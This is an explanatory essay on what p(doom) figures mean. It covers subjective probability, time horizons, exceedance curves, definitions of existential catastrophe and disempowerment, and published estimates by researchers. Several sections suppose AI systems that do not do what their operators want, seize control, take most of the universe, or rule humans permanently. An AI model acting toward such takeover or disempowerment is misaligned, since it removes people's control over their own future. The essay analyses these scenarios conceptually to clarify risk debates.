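# Single p(doom) figures and the distribution of AI harm behind them

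## What a p(doom) figure is

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability, usually given as a percentage, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to an outcome they consider doom. Doom often means the death of all humans, but many people also count futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, and some count very large disasters that leave survivors. People can therefore mean different things by the same percentage, and those who largely agree about what AI will do can still give different percentages.

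The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that frightening people might simply be good marketing. The term was used mostly by the forum's community and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent scientists began to warn about AI in public. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023) quoted the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, whom strangers had casually asked for his figure at two technology events that year.

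General news coverage followed in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew more than 160 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Financial Express's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported this as his personal view. Later that month, Financial Times columnist Tim Harford described the term "p(doom)" as "suddenly mainstream".

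### A degree of belief

A p(doom) figure is a person's judgment of how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. It cannot be a frequency, like a rate of car accidents, because nobody can count how often advanced AI has ended that way. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed the second usage in the 1920s, defining a probability as a private assessment of how likely an event is, given the evidence a person has (Understanding Uncertainty, *Subjective degree of belief*).

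Kaplan and Garrick attach a number to such a belief by comparing it with a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. So a person with a p(doom) of 10% is as confident of doom as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower.

It is harder to find out whether the person really holds that belief, or whether it is accurate. One traditional method is to ask what bets they would accept, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for an event that nobody can verify. A bet on extinction has much the same problem, since nobody would be alive to collect. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by specifying an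 event and a deadline and then waiting, but notes that this is unsatisfactory when the event is everyone's death.

*We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on the figures that circulated in September 2026, argues that writing them as percentages, like lottery odds, creates an illusion of precision. Lottery odds come from a known distribution, but there are no past cases from which to build one for AI catastrophe. Some critics conclude that the percentages are spurious, but the essay accepts them so long as everyone understands them as subjective confidence. This reading seems right to us and fits how careful forecasters present the figures.

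The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10, and warned that the estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 30%. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even this range surprisingly narrow for such a topic. It is also a little unclear what an error margin on a belief could mean. A commenter under that post suggested that Ord was describing how far new information might move him, which seems to us the most natural interpretation. MichaelA also notes that one person can hold both an all-things-considered view and an "independent impression", meaning what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions, and that the two can have very different numbers.

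### What a complete statement fixes

A probability has a definite meaning only once the speaker has specified the event, the period covered, the conditions assumed, and whether the figure already allows for what people will do to prevent the event. A p(doom) figure given on its own usually leaves at least two of these unspecified.

The event includes a cause as well as an outcome. According to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), many people use the term for other dangers too, such as nuclear war and climate change. Restricting it to AI does not remove the difficulty. MichaelA lists five ways in which AI might bring about a catastrophe:

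- a system does not try to do what its operators want;
- a system tries to, and makes a catastrophic mistake;
- a system faithfully serves operators who are malicious or hungry for power;
- a system follows the values people think they hold, which differ from the ones they would hold on reflection;
- a system with no goals of its own upsets something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers.

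After reading Ord's chapter closely, MichaelA could not tell which of these the 1 in 10 covered.

A p(doom) figure depends on its time horizon, because a later deadline can raise the probability but not lower it. Justin Helps, who makes the science channel Primer, gave a p(doom) of 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040 in an interview with Liron Shapira, *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*. Together, these figures imply that if doom has not happened by 2040, the probability that it happens by 2100 is about 68% (65/95). King reports that some people have the next 5 to 10 years in mind and others the next 80 to 200, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time at all. In the discussion of King's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter described the view that today's language models will never reach human-level general intelligence, but that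 systems that do reach it will be hard to align with human aims. Someone with this view could give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

Conditions can move a figure just as far. Helps gave a third number in the same interview, 95%, in answer to a narrower question: if AI becomes able to kill us, will it? Write C for the event that AI gains that ability by 2100. Doom of this kind cannot happen without C, so

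P(doom) = P(C) × P(doom given C).

If the 95% also applies to the period up to 2100, the two figures imply that Helps puts P(C) at about 0.70 / 0.95, or 74%. People who heard only "5%", only "70%" or only "95%" would form quite different impressions of Helps.

The most common condition is that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, recommends separating the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the probability of doom all things considered, because how hard superintelligence is to handle and how well humanity will handle it are different questions. A commenter replied that developers will be using other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger. That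 is a fair objection to treating the conditional figure as a forecast, but not to stating which figure one is giving.

Speakers leave their assumptions about countermeasures unstated more often than any others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complains in the thread which that post reproduces that listeners need "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, for example, gives a figure of around 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the US government preventing anyone on the planet from creating superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. Without that expected intervention, the figure would be close to 100%. Ord's estimates also depend on how people respond. He puts the total existential risk from all sources this century at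 one in six, assuming humanity wakes up to the danger and acts, and at about double that if it carries on as usual.

A figure that includes countermeasures can also fall either because people reduced the risk or because new evidence makes it look smaller. Ord separates the two in the case of climate change. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the plausible range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which makes extreme warming look less likely without changing the climate itself. If someone's p(doom) drops from 30% to 20%, the drop alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

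### Severity and the exceedance curve

Doom is a yes-or-no event, but harm from AI can vary in severity. Let X be the severity of that harm on some stated scale, which for now is the share of the world's population that dies because of AI by 2100. The value of X is unknown, so a forecaster treats it as a random variable. The forecaster's severity distribution is the full set of probabilities over the possible values of X, including little or no harm.

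The same information can take the form of an exceedance curve, which gives, for each level of severity x, the probability that harm is at least that great:

S(x) = P(X ≥ x).

The curve starts at 100%, because harm is certain to be at least zero, and stays level or falls as x rises.

Engineers have drawn such curves for decades. In Kaplan and Garrick's version, an analyst lists the scenarios that could occur, gives each a probability and an amount of damage, sorts them by damage, and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. The analyst also includes a category for scenarios nobody has thought of yet and gives it a probability. Kaplan and Garrick write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, traces the best-known type of curve, which plots the probability of N or more deaths, to the nuclear industry of the 1960s.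 Engineers plot the whole curve because a danger made up of many small accidents can have the same average as one made up of a few enormous ones.

Here is a severity distribution for one imaginary forecaster. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of world population that dies because of AI by 2100 | Probability of this band | Lower edge of band, x | S(x), probability of at least x |
|---|---|---|---|
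| Under 0.1% (fewer than about 8 million people) | 70% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% to under 10% | 15% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10% to under 50% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% to under 100% | 4% | 50% | 9% |
| 100% (extinction) | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The last column is a running total of the second, starting from the bottom row: 5%, then 5 + 4 = 9%, then 9 + 6 = 15%, and so on.

Now suppose someone asks this forecaster for a p(doom). The answer depends on the threshold t, the level of severity at which an outcome starts to count as doom. If only extinction counts, the answer is 5%. If the death of half of humanity is enough, it is 9%, and with a threshold of one tenth it is 15%. Someone who would call 8 million deaths doom should answer 30%. In each case

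p(doom) = S(t),

a single point on the curve. Four people could hold exactly the beliefs in the table and report figures that differ by a factor of six, without disagreeing about anything that AI will do.

Each time horizon has its own curve. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast several levels of harm, from a thousand deaths to the death of 10% of the world's population. The forecast probability of AI killing roughly a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Both figures use the same threshold, but they are points on different curves.

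### Deaths and the value of the future

Deaths are only one possible scale for harm, and the project Harford describes also includes questions about financial losses. In writing about AI risk, the main alternative is the value of the future that humanity loses. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard illustration of how much this scale can differ from a count of deaths, as The New York Review of Books recounts. He compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see the larger moral difference as the one between peace and the 99% war. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much larger, even though it adds only one percentage point to the share of people killed, because it destroys everything that later generations might have had.

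Parfit's three cases rank in the same order by deaths and by lost future value, and only the gaps between them change. AI outcomes can rank differently on the two scales. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors fully recover, is far worse in deaths than a future in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control over their collective affairs. Many people would judge the loss of control to be worse in terms of future value, though that depends on how well people would live under it and how much one cares about possible future generations.

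So the formula p(doom) = S(t) needs a scale as well as a threshold. A speaker who counts both extinction and permanent loss of control as doom, but not a disaster followed by recovery, is using a threshold on some scale of future value rather than deaths, even if they have never spelled that scale out. Kaplan and Garrick handle several kinds of harm by giving X more than one component, so that the curve becomes a surface. Their example is a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, for which a table gives the probability that at least a certain number of people each receive at least a certain dose of radiation. A similar surface for AI could have deaths on one axis and lost future value on the other.

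### Whether doom happens and whether it is already unavoidable

People normally use p(doom) to mean the probability that catastrophe happens. Because "doomed" in ordinary English implies that the outcome is unavoidable, the term can also be read as the probability that catastrophe is already unavoidable. This second probability cannot exceed the first, since anything unavoidable will happen, but it can be much smaller. A person might put the chance of doom at 30% and the chance that it is already unavoidable at 4%. The other 26 points then belong to futures in which people could still have prevented the catastrophe but failed to.

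Someone can give a very high figure without being fatalistic. *In partial defence of p(doom)* pairs an 80% figure with a named intervention that would prevent the outcome, and with doubt about whether the government will carry it out. To ask directly about avoidability, Yudkowsky would rather have people name the smallest policy they think would be enough to prevent extinction. Commenters objected that no policy makes extinction impossible, and that the question is hard to answer without specifying how low the remaining probability must be.

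## Extinction, disempowerment and curtailed potential

Most people who give a p(doom) have a kind of outcome in mind rather than a chosen scale and threshold. The outcome is usually extinction, disempowerment (humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future) or curtailed potential (the future falls permanently far short of what it could have been, whether or not people live well). Philosophers also use a wider term, "existential catastrophe", for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of such a catastrophe.

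### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome affects humankind as a whole and leaves it unable to recover. Bostrom called other global disasters "endurable", such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, but he added that the label does not make them acceptable.

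Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording in two places. Extinction now has to be "premature", because physics will end all life eventually, and a civilisation that dies out after realising a good part of its potential has succeeded. The potential is now potential "for desirable future development", which writes a judgement about value into the definition. Bostrom distinguishes four classes:

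- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible);
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly allows only a small part of the possible value;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

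Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but identifying a flawed realisation or a ruination requires deciding what would have been valuable, as Bostrom acknowledges.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. By that definition, humanity is not extinct if every human dies but intelligent machines survive, though in ordinary English it would be.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because it also destroys that potential, and he uses "humanity" in the broad sense. He describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential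 catastrophe*, considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's from 2013.

The literature on disempowerment is more recent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". In their account, AI gradually takes over people's work in the economy, culture and government, and as those systems come to depend less on people, they also respond less to them. Losses of influence in one area lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture in turn affects economic and political behaviour. They argue that this could happen without a war between people and machines, that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

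*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual accounts, contrasts them with older scenarios in which AI systems seize control quickly. The speed matters a great deal for prevention, but whether the result is disempowerment depends only on who has control at the end and whether they can ever lose it.

### How large a loss counts

"Potential" is a vague word, and Greaves tries three ways of making it precise. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this reading with the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not dropped, yet the takeover looks like exactly the sort of event the concept is meant to cover. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. That excludes too much,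 because people act badly in many of the feared scenarios.

The reading Greaves prefers uses expected value, which is the average of the values of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large enough fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving aside some details about which probabilities to use, the condition is

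V(now) − V(after the event) > α × (V(now) − V(immediate extinction)),

where V is expected value and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves writes that 90% is a reasonable choice for α, but that 50% would be reasonable too.

Suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future as things stand has an expected value of 100. An event that cuts this to 30 removes 70% of it, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two people could agree on every probability and value and still classify the event differently. Ord leaves the cut-off vague on purpose, saying only that the greater part of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining.

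Another awkward consequence of using expected value is that the loss depends on what a person expected beforehand. Suppose a modest future is worth 10 and a splendid one 1,000, with extinction still at 0. Someone who thinks the two futures equally likely starts with an expected value of 505, so learning that humanity is bound for the modest one is a loss of 98%. Someone who gives the splendid future only a 0.1% chance starts at about 11 and loses 9%. The same event is therefore an existential catastrophe for the first person but not for the second. More generally, Greaves points out that an outcome which is already almost certain cannot be a catastrophe on this definition, because it is close to being the status quo.

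### How the outcomes overlap

Humanity could go extinct without an AI takeover. The possible causes Bostrom lists include an all-out nuclear war and an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality, released by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". AI could contribute to either without taking power, so a p(doom) that covers only takeover leaves out these deaths.

A takeover need not kill everyone, either. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists badly programmed superintelligence as a cause of extinction, with the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. The paper also lists it among what Bostrom calls "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Kulveit and colleagues also think that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing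 takes substantial resources and people without influence might not keep them. If AIs take control in 2050 and the last humans die in 2150, a forecast that stops at 2100 would include the disempowerment but not the extinction.

Humanity's potential can also shrink while its welfare rises. One form of stagnation Bostrom describes is a plateau somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. People living then could be richer and healthier than anyone alive today, and stay that way. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be disastrous.

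*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a totalitarian regime could take over with little or no bloodshed or economic damage, whereas an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would probably kill a great many people.

Finally, people can curtail their own potential while fully in control. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismally flawed. Disempowerment can also leave humanity's potential intact if whoever takes control uses that control well enough, which is one of the harder cases for all of these definitions.

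### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five outcomes. "Existential catastrophe" has the sense that Bostrom and Ord give it.

| Outcome | Do all humans die? | Do humans lose control of their future? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the solar system and AIs take the rest | No | Yes, over almost everything outside it | Yes, unless the AIs do something valuable with the rest |
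| A benign AI rules permanently | No | Yes | Only if much of a good future's value lies in self-government, or the ruler falls far short |
| Digital successors replace humans, who approve | Yes, unless the successors are the same people in another form | Nobody is left to lose it | Only if the successors' future has little value |
| AI makes a human dictatorship permanent | No | Yes, apart from the rulers | Yes, if the regime rules out most of the possible value |
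| A billion people die and civilisation recovers | No | No | No |

**Humans keep the solar system.** AIs might leave humanity the sun and its planets, let people govern themselves there, and take everything else. Life could be better than it has ever been, but far fewer people could ever live. In Bostrom's 2013 paper, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years comes to 10^18 years of human life, while the lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10^34 years. Keeping only Earth would therefore leave humanity about one part in 10^16 of that total. This is a drastic loss if value adds up across lives and a possible life counts as much as an actual one.

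Bostrom adopts those two assumptions as a simplification, and many people reject them. On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, an outcome is, roughly, bad only if it is bad for someone. It is then hard to say who is harmed, because the people who would have lived around other stars never exist and everyone who does exist is doing well.

The verdict also depends on what the AIs do beyond the solar system. They are intelligent life that originated on Earth, so their achievements could count as humanity's in Bostrom's sense. Little may be lost if they fill the galaxies with flourishing minds, but nearly everything is lost if they fill them with paperclips (the stock example of a worthless goal that an AI might pursue). Critics of the more pessimistic reading add that an AI which sets a solar system aside for humans can't have entirely alien values, and would probably do some good elsewhere too.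 That is plausible, but sparing one star means giving up almost none of the resources available to such an AI, so it is weak evidence of how the AI would use the rest.

**A benign AI rules permanently.** This is disempowerment by definition. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much of a future's value lies in people running it themselves. Someone who cares only about welfare should call the outcome a success if welfare is high enough and widespread enough. But a person who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes human life worthwhile can call it a catastrophe even if nobody is ever unhappy. Greaves allows for this second view, noting that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe.

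In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, counts a future as good for humanity only if biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings when they choose to, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A world in which AIs let a few people grow into grander but purely ornamental roles would not qualify. Nesov also explains that many readers won't see the problem because they already feel disempowered and are fine with it.

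One argument against permanent benign rule does not depend on valuing self-government for its own sake. Bostrom thinks our present understanding of value may well be confused, and that humanity should therefore preserve its ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Humanity would lose that ability under a ruler that fixed the best current idea of a good life for all time. The objection is strong against an AI that enforces a fixed plan and weaker against one that keeps learning what people want and changes course, though people would still have to trust it to do so.

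**Digital successors replace humans.** Suppose people come to regard digital minds as their children, stop having biological ones, and die out contentedly. On the plain reading this is extinction, because every human is dead. It is not automatically extinction under Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Greaves likewise holds that replacement by another kind of entity need not be a catastrophe if the successors share the intelligence and capacity for experience that made humans matter morally.

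An outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if humans approve of it. Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation is a rich, capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Ord includes among existential catastrophes a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines incapable of feeling because we didn't realise how much less valuable they were. Greaves notes in a footnote that a takeover by unfeeling machines need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

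Part of this disagreement is factual, since nobody knows which machines would be conscious. The rest is about whether the human species matters in itself. Someone who thinks it does will call the outcome doom whatever the successors are like. Bostrom takes nearly the opposite position, that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe, and so could count as doom too.

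**AI makes a dictatorship permanent.** In this scenario, some humans keep control and the rest lose it. The definition of disempowerment does not make clear whether this counts. It does not count if every human must lose control, but it does if the definition refers to humanity collectively. Anyone whose p(doom) means AI takeover might well exclude this outcome, even though AI makes it permanent.

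Ord and Greaves treat a global regime that condemns most future people to terrible lives with no prospect of escape as a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom is more guarded in his 2002 paper. He describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence and shapes the world around its own values, and says that whether this is a "shriek" depends on those values. A permanent autocracy whose subjects flourish would raise the same question about self-government as the benign AI.

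This case depends heavily on permanence, which may be invisible at the time. Greaves describes a dictatorship that powerful AI has secretly made impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows, and everyone else organises resistance and keeps hoping, perhaps for as long as humanity lasts. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that discovering the lock-in would only be evidence of it. Forecasts of such an outcome may be impossible to score, because the people living through it may never be able to tell that it has happened.

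None of the definitions covers a catastrophe in which **a billion people die and civilisation recovers**, although it would be the deadliest event in history. Bostrom's most conservative estimate is that the future holds at least 10^16 lives on Earth alone, so a billion deaths would be at most one ten-millionth of the loss from extinction. The same arithmetic leads to the claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

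*Endgame Philosophy* objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and demotes mass suffering to a lesser category whenever humanity survives. The criticism is fair if "existential" means "most serious". It is weaker if the word only names a type of event, and Bostrom does say that endurable disasters can be extremely horrible. But someone who thinks the death of an existing person matters much more than the absence of a possible one has no reason to accept the ranking, and would want p(doom) to cover a disaster that kills a billion people.

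The case also assumes that civilisation is certain to recover, which nobody could know at the time. Bostrom expects it would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and thinks anyone who predicts otherwise should explain why. A small chance of no recovery would be a small existential risk on top of the billion deaths.

Greaves uses an extreme example to show that the permanence of a loss is separate from its size. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could match that of extinction. Greaves suggests requiring permanence to exclude such cases, on the practical ground that nobody realistically expects one, though it would be hard to argue that the event was less terrible because it ended.

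### Can a low p(doom) hide a high existential risk?

Nesov argues that many apparently reassuring p(doom) figures come from very bleak forecasts. On this argument, someone can give a p(doom) of 20% and still put the probability of existential catastrophe at 90–98%, if they don't count permanent disempowerment as doom.

An invented forecast shows how the numbers fit together:

- 15%: every human dies;
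- 5%: humans survive in cruel conditions;
- 72%: humans live comfortably on Earth, and AIs with worthless goals take almost everything else;
- 8%: humanity keeps its long-term prospects.

The forecaster who counts only deaths and cruelty as doom gives a p(doom) of 20%, but the probability of existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition is 92%. Both figures are correct, and a listener who hears only the first could easily think the forecaster expects an 80% chance of things turning out well.

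Nesov suspects that some people benefit from this confusion. A low p(doom) is fairly easy to defend, and it can be used in place of the much stronger claim that existential risk is low. Nesov's example is Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0–10% in an interview. Nesov thinks this was an unusual claim if Mann meant Bostrom's concept rather than extinction. The confusion can also help pessimists. Someone might defend a very high p(doom) by counting moderate disempowerment, while putting the probability of extinction at only about 50%.

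Suppose two people both think that disempowerment is very likely and extinction is not. One counts disempowerment as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90%. The other counts only extinction, gives 5%, and adds that AI is worth building anyway. The first takes this to mean that the second thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when the second expects it and thinks AI is worth building despite it. They then argue about whether AIs would kill everyone, although they already agree about that.

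The most common reply is that people don't use "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense. They call a war existential if it could destroy a country, but not if it would only limit the country's growth. On this view, the term has drifted towards its ordinary meaning. Forecasters who give a low figure for existential risk mean extinction, or something about as bad, and expect their listeners to understand that, so they aren't hiding anything.

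This claim about usage is probably right for many speakers, but it does not answer Nesov's complaint. If some people use a word in the original sense and others in the newer one, a percentage attached to it is ambiguous whichever group is larger. Nesov recommends that people say where they stand on permanent disempowerment, not that everyone adopt Bostrom's meaning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has published separate probabilities of roughly this kind, and informal polls have asked people which outcomes they would call doom.

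Another reply is that most people judge a future by comparing it with the present, so they see a comfortable life on Earth as a gain and the distant galaxies as something they never had. Nesov answers that humanity may be the only intelligent life in a position to claim those galaxies, and that there is no reason to give them up. But humanity might never have reached them anyway, either because of some other disaster or because people decided the trip wasn't worth the resources. It is also strange to call people doomed if they are all flourishing on Earth.

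Some critics also think the middle outcome is very unlikely, because an AI strong enough to take most of the universe yet considerate enough to leave people alone would need an implausible balance of motives. If they are right, extinction and existential catastrophe have almost the same probability, and it hardly matters which one a speaker means. Nesov replies that people who disagree about this still need to understand each other. Someone who expects no middle outcomes can use "doom" without noticing the ambiguity, and a listener who expects many of them will misunderstand.

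The 90–98% range also depends on a strict cut-off. A future that lost 99% of humanity's potential could still be astonishingly good by any present standard. One participant in the debate keeps the term "existential catastrophe" but in practice reserves it for losses above 99.999%, to avoid counting wonderful futures as disasters. Keeping one star out of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that Nesov considers reachable would still count as a catastrophe under that threshold, but keeping one galaxy in every thousand would not, because the loss would be 99.9%.

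### Words and values

The dispute over whether "existential" should cover a missed cosmic future is about words. People can end it by giving separate probabilities for extinction, for disempowerment with survivors, and for any other outcome they care about. The 90% and 5% in the example above would then no longer appear to conflict.

Other disagreements remain when everyone uses the same list. Some are factual, such as whether digital successors would be conscious, or whether an AI that spares humans would do anything worthwhile elsewhere. The rest are about values, and Greaves shows that they concern more than the value of distant galaxies. Philosophers disagree even about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. People who think reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness may doubt that it would be, as may those who think humans do more harm than good to other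 animals. They could still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as one of the worst possible outcomes, and a p(doom) that counts only extinction would leave it out.

These differences affect what people would choose. Suppose two people agree that building superintelligence now would probably end in comfortable disempowerment, and that waiting eighty years would give humanity a much better chance of keeping its long-term prospects. Nearly everyone alive today would die during the wait, including many whom superintelligence might have saved. If one of the two wants the best long-run future, that person should wait, while the other may prefer to build if they care mainly about people already alive.

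Both could appeal to Bostrom's definition. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if "desirable" gives special weight to people now living, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would have died by then. He left open whether "desirable" should be read that way.

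## What published figures have counted as doom

Lists of p(doom) figures usually give a name and a percentage but not the event the percentage refers to. The table below gives what seven well-known people said, with their own words in quotation marks.

| Speaker and date | Event | Probability | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI could "kill all humans" | Above 10% | "within the next decade" | None stated |
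| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | Mostly the next ten years or less | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, June 2024 | An existential threat from AI | Above 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for other people's views | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A decade | None stated |
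| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None stated | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | About 20% | None stated | None stated |
| Yann LeCun, quoted in September 2026 | Doom, undefined | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None stated | None stated |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 1 in 10 | The next 100 years | Allows for people's efforts to prevent it |

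Only three of the eight statements are plainly about everyone dying: Hubinger's, Irving's and Hinton's second one.

### What the speakers said

Hubinger's statement is the most exact, but "above 10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed it beside posts by two colleagues, who gave no numbers and described slightly different events. Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen in the next few years.

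Readers soon treated the three as one claim. Axios introduced them all as a warning that AI could destroy humans this decade. A week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's figure as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030, less than half the restated figure.

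Irving was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He does not claim the number is precise, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). He explained where it came from elsewhere, in remarks quoted in Russian translation in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. Some years ago he had settled on a range of 10–90% because he didn't feel able to narrow it further. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

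This is reasonable, because a person who finds 10% and 90% equally plausible should act as if the probability were 50%. But a listener can't tell this 50% from that of someone who studied the problem and found the considerations evenly balanced. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the same two bounds without reducing them to a single figure. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who, assuming very powerful AI arrives soon, put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

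It is also unclear whether Irving's figure assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. It appears in some lists as conditional on that, though the sentence in the essay includes no such condition. If he thinks superintelligence is 80% likely, an unconditional 50% would imply a 62.5% risk given superintelligence, while a conditional 50% would imply a 40% overall risk. The time period is also imprecise. In the Russian version, most of the danger comes from actions in the next few years, up to about ten, but that may be when the decisions leading to the deaths are made, rather than when the deaths occur.

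Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2024 that he personally puts the existential threat above 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations published by If Anyone Builds It. He gave 10–20% after taking account of people who think the risk is lower. Both figures can be sincere, because the first is an "independent impression" and the second is an all-things-considered view, a distinction MichaelA drew. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton repeated the 10–20% figure on CNN in August 2026 and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

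A month later the BBC's Newsnight programme asked Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as answering that this seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", although nobody knows how to estimate it. Taken literally, the August and September figures are consistent only if everyone dying within ten years makes up at least half of the existential risk from AI. Hinton probably didn't mean anything so specific. The event, the period and the number had appeared in Hubinger's post a few days before, and Hinton may only have meant that somebody else's estimate wasn't silly.

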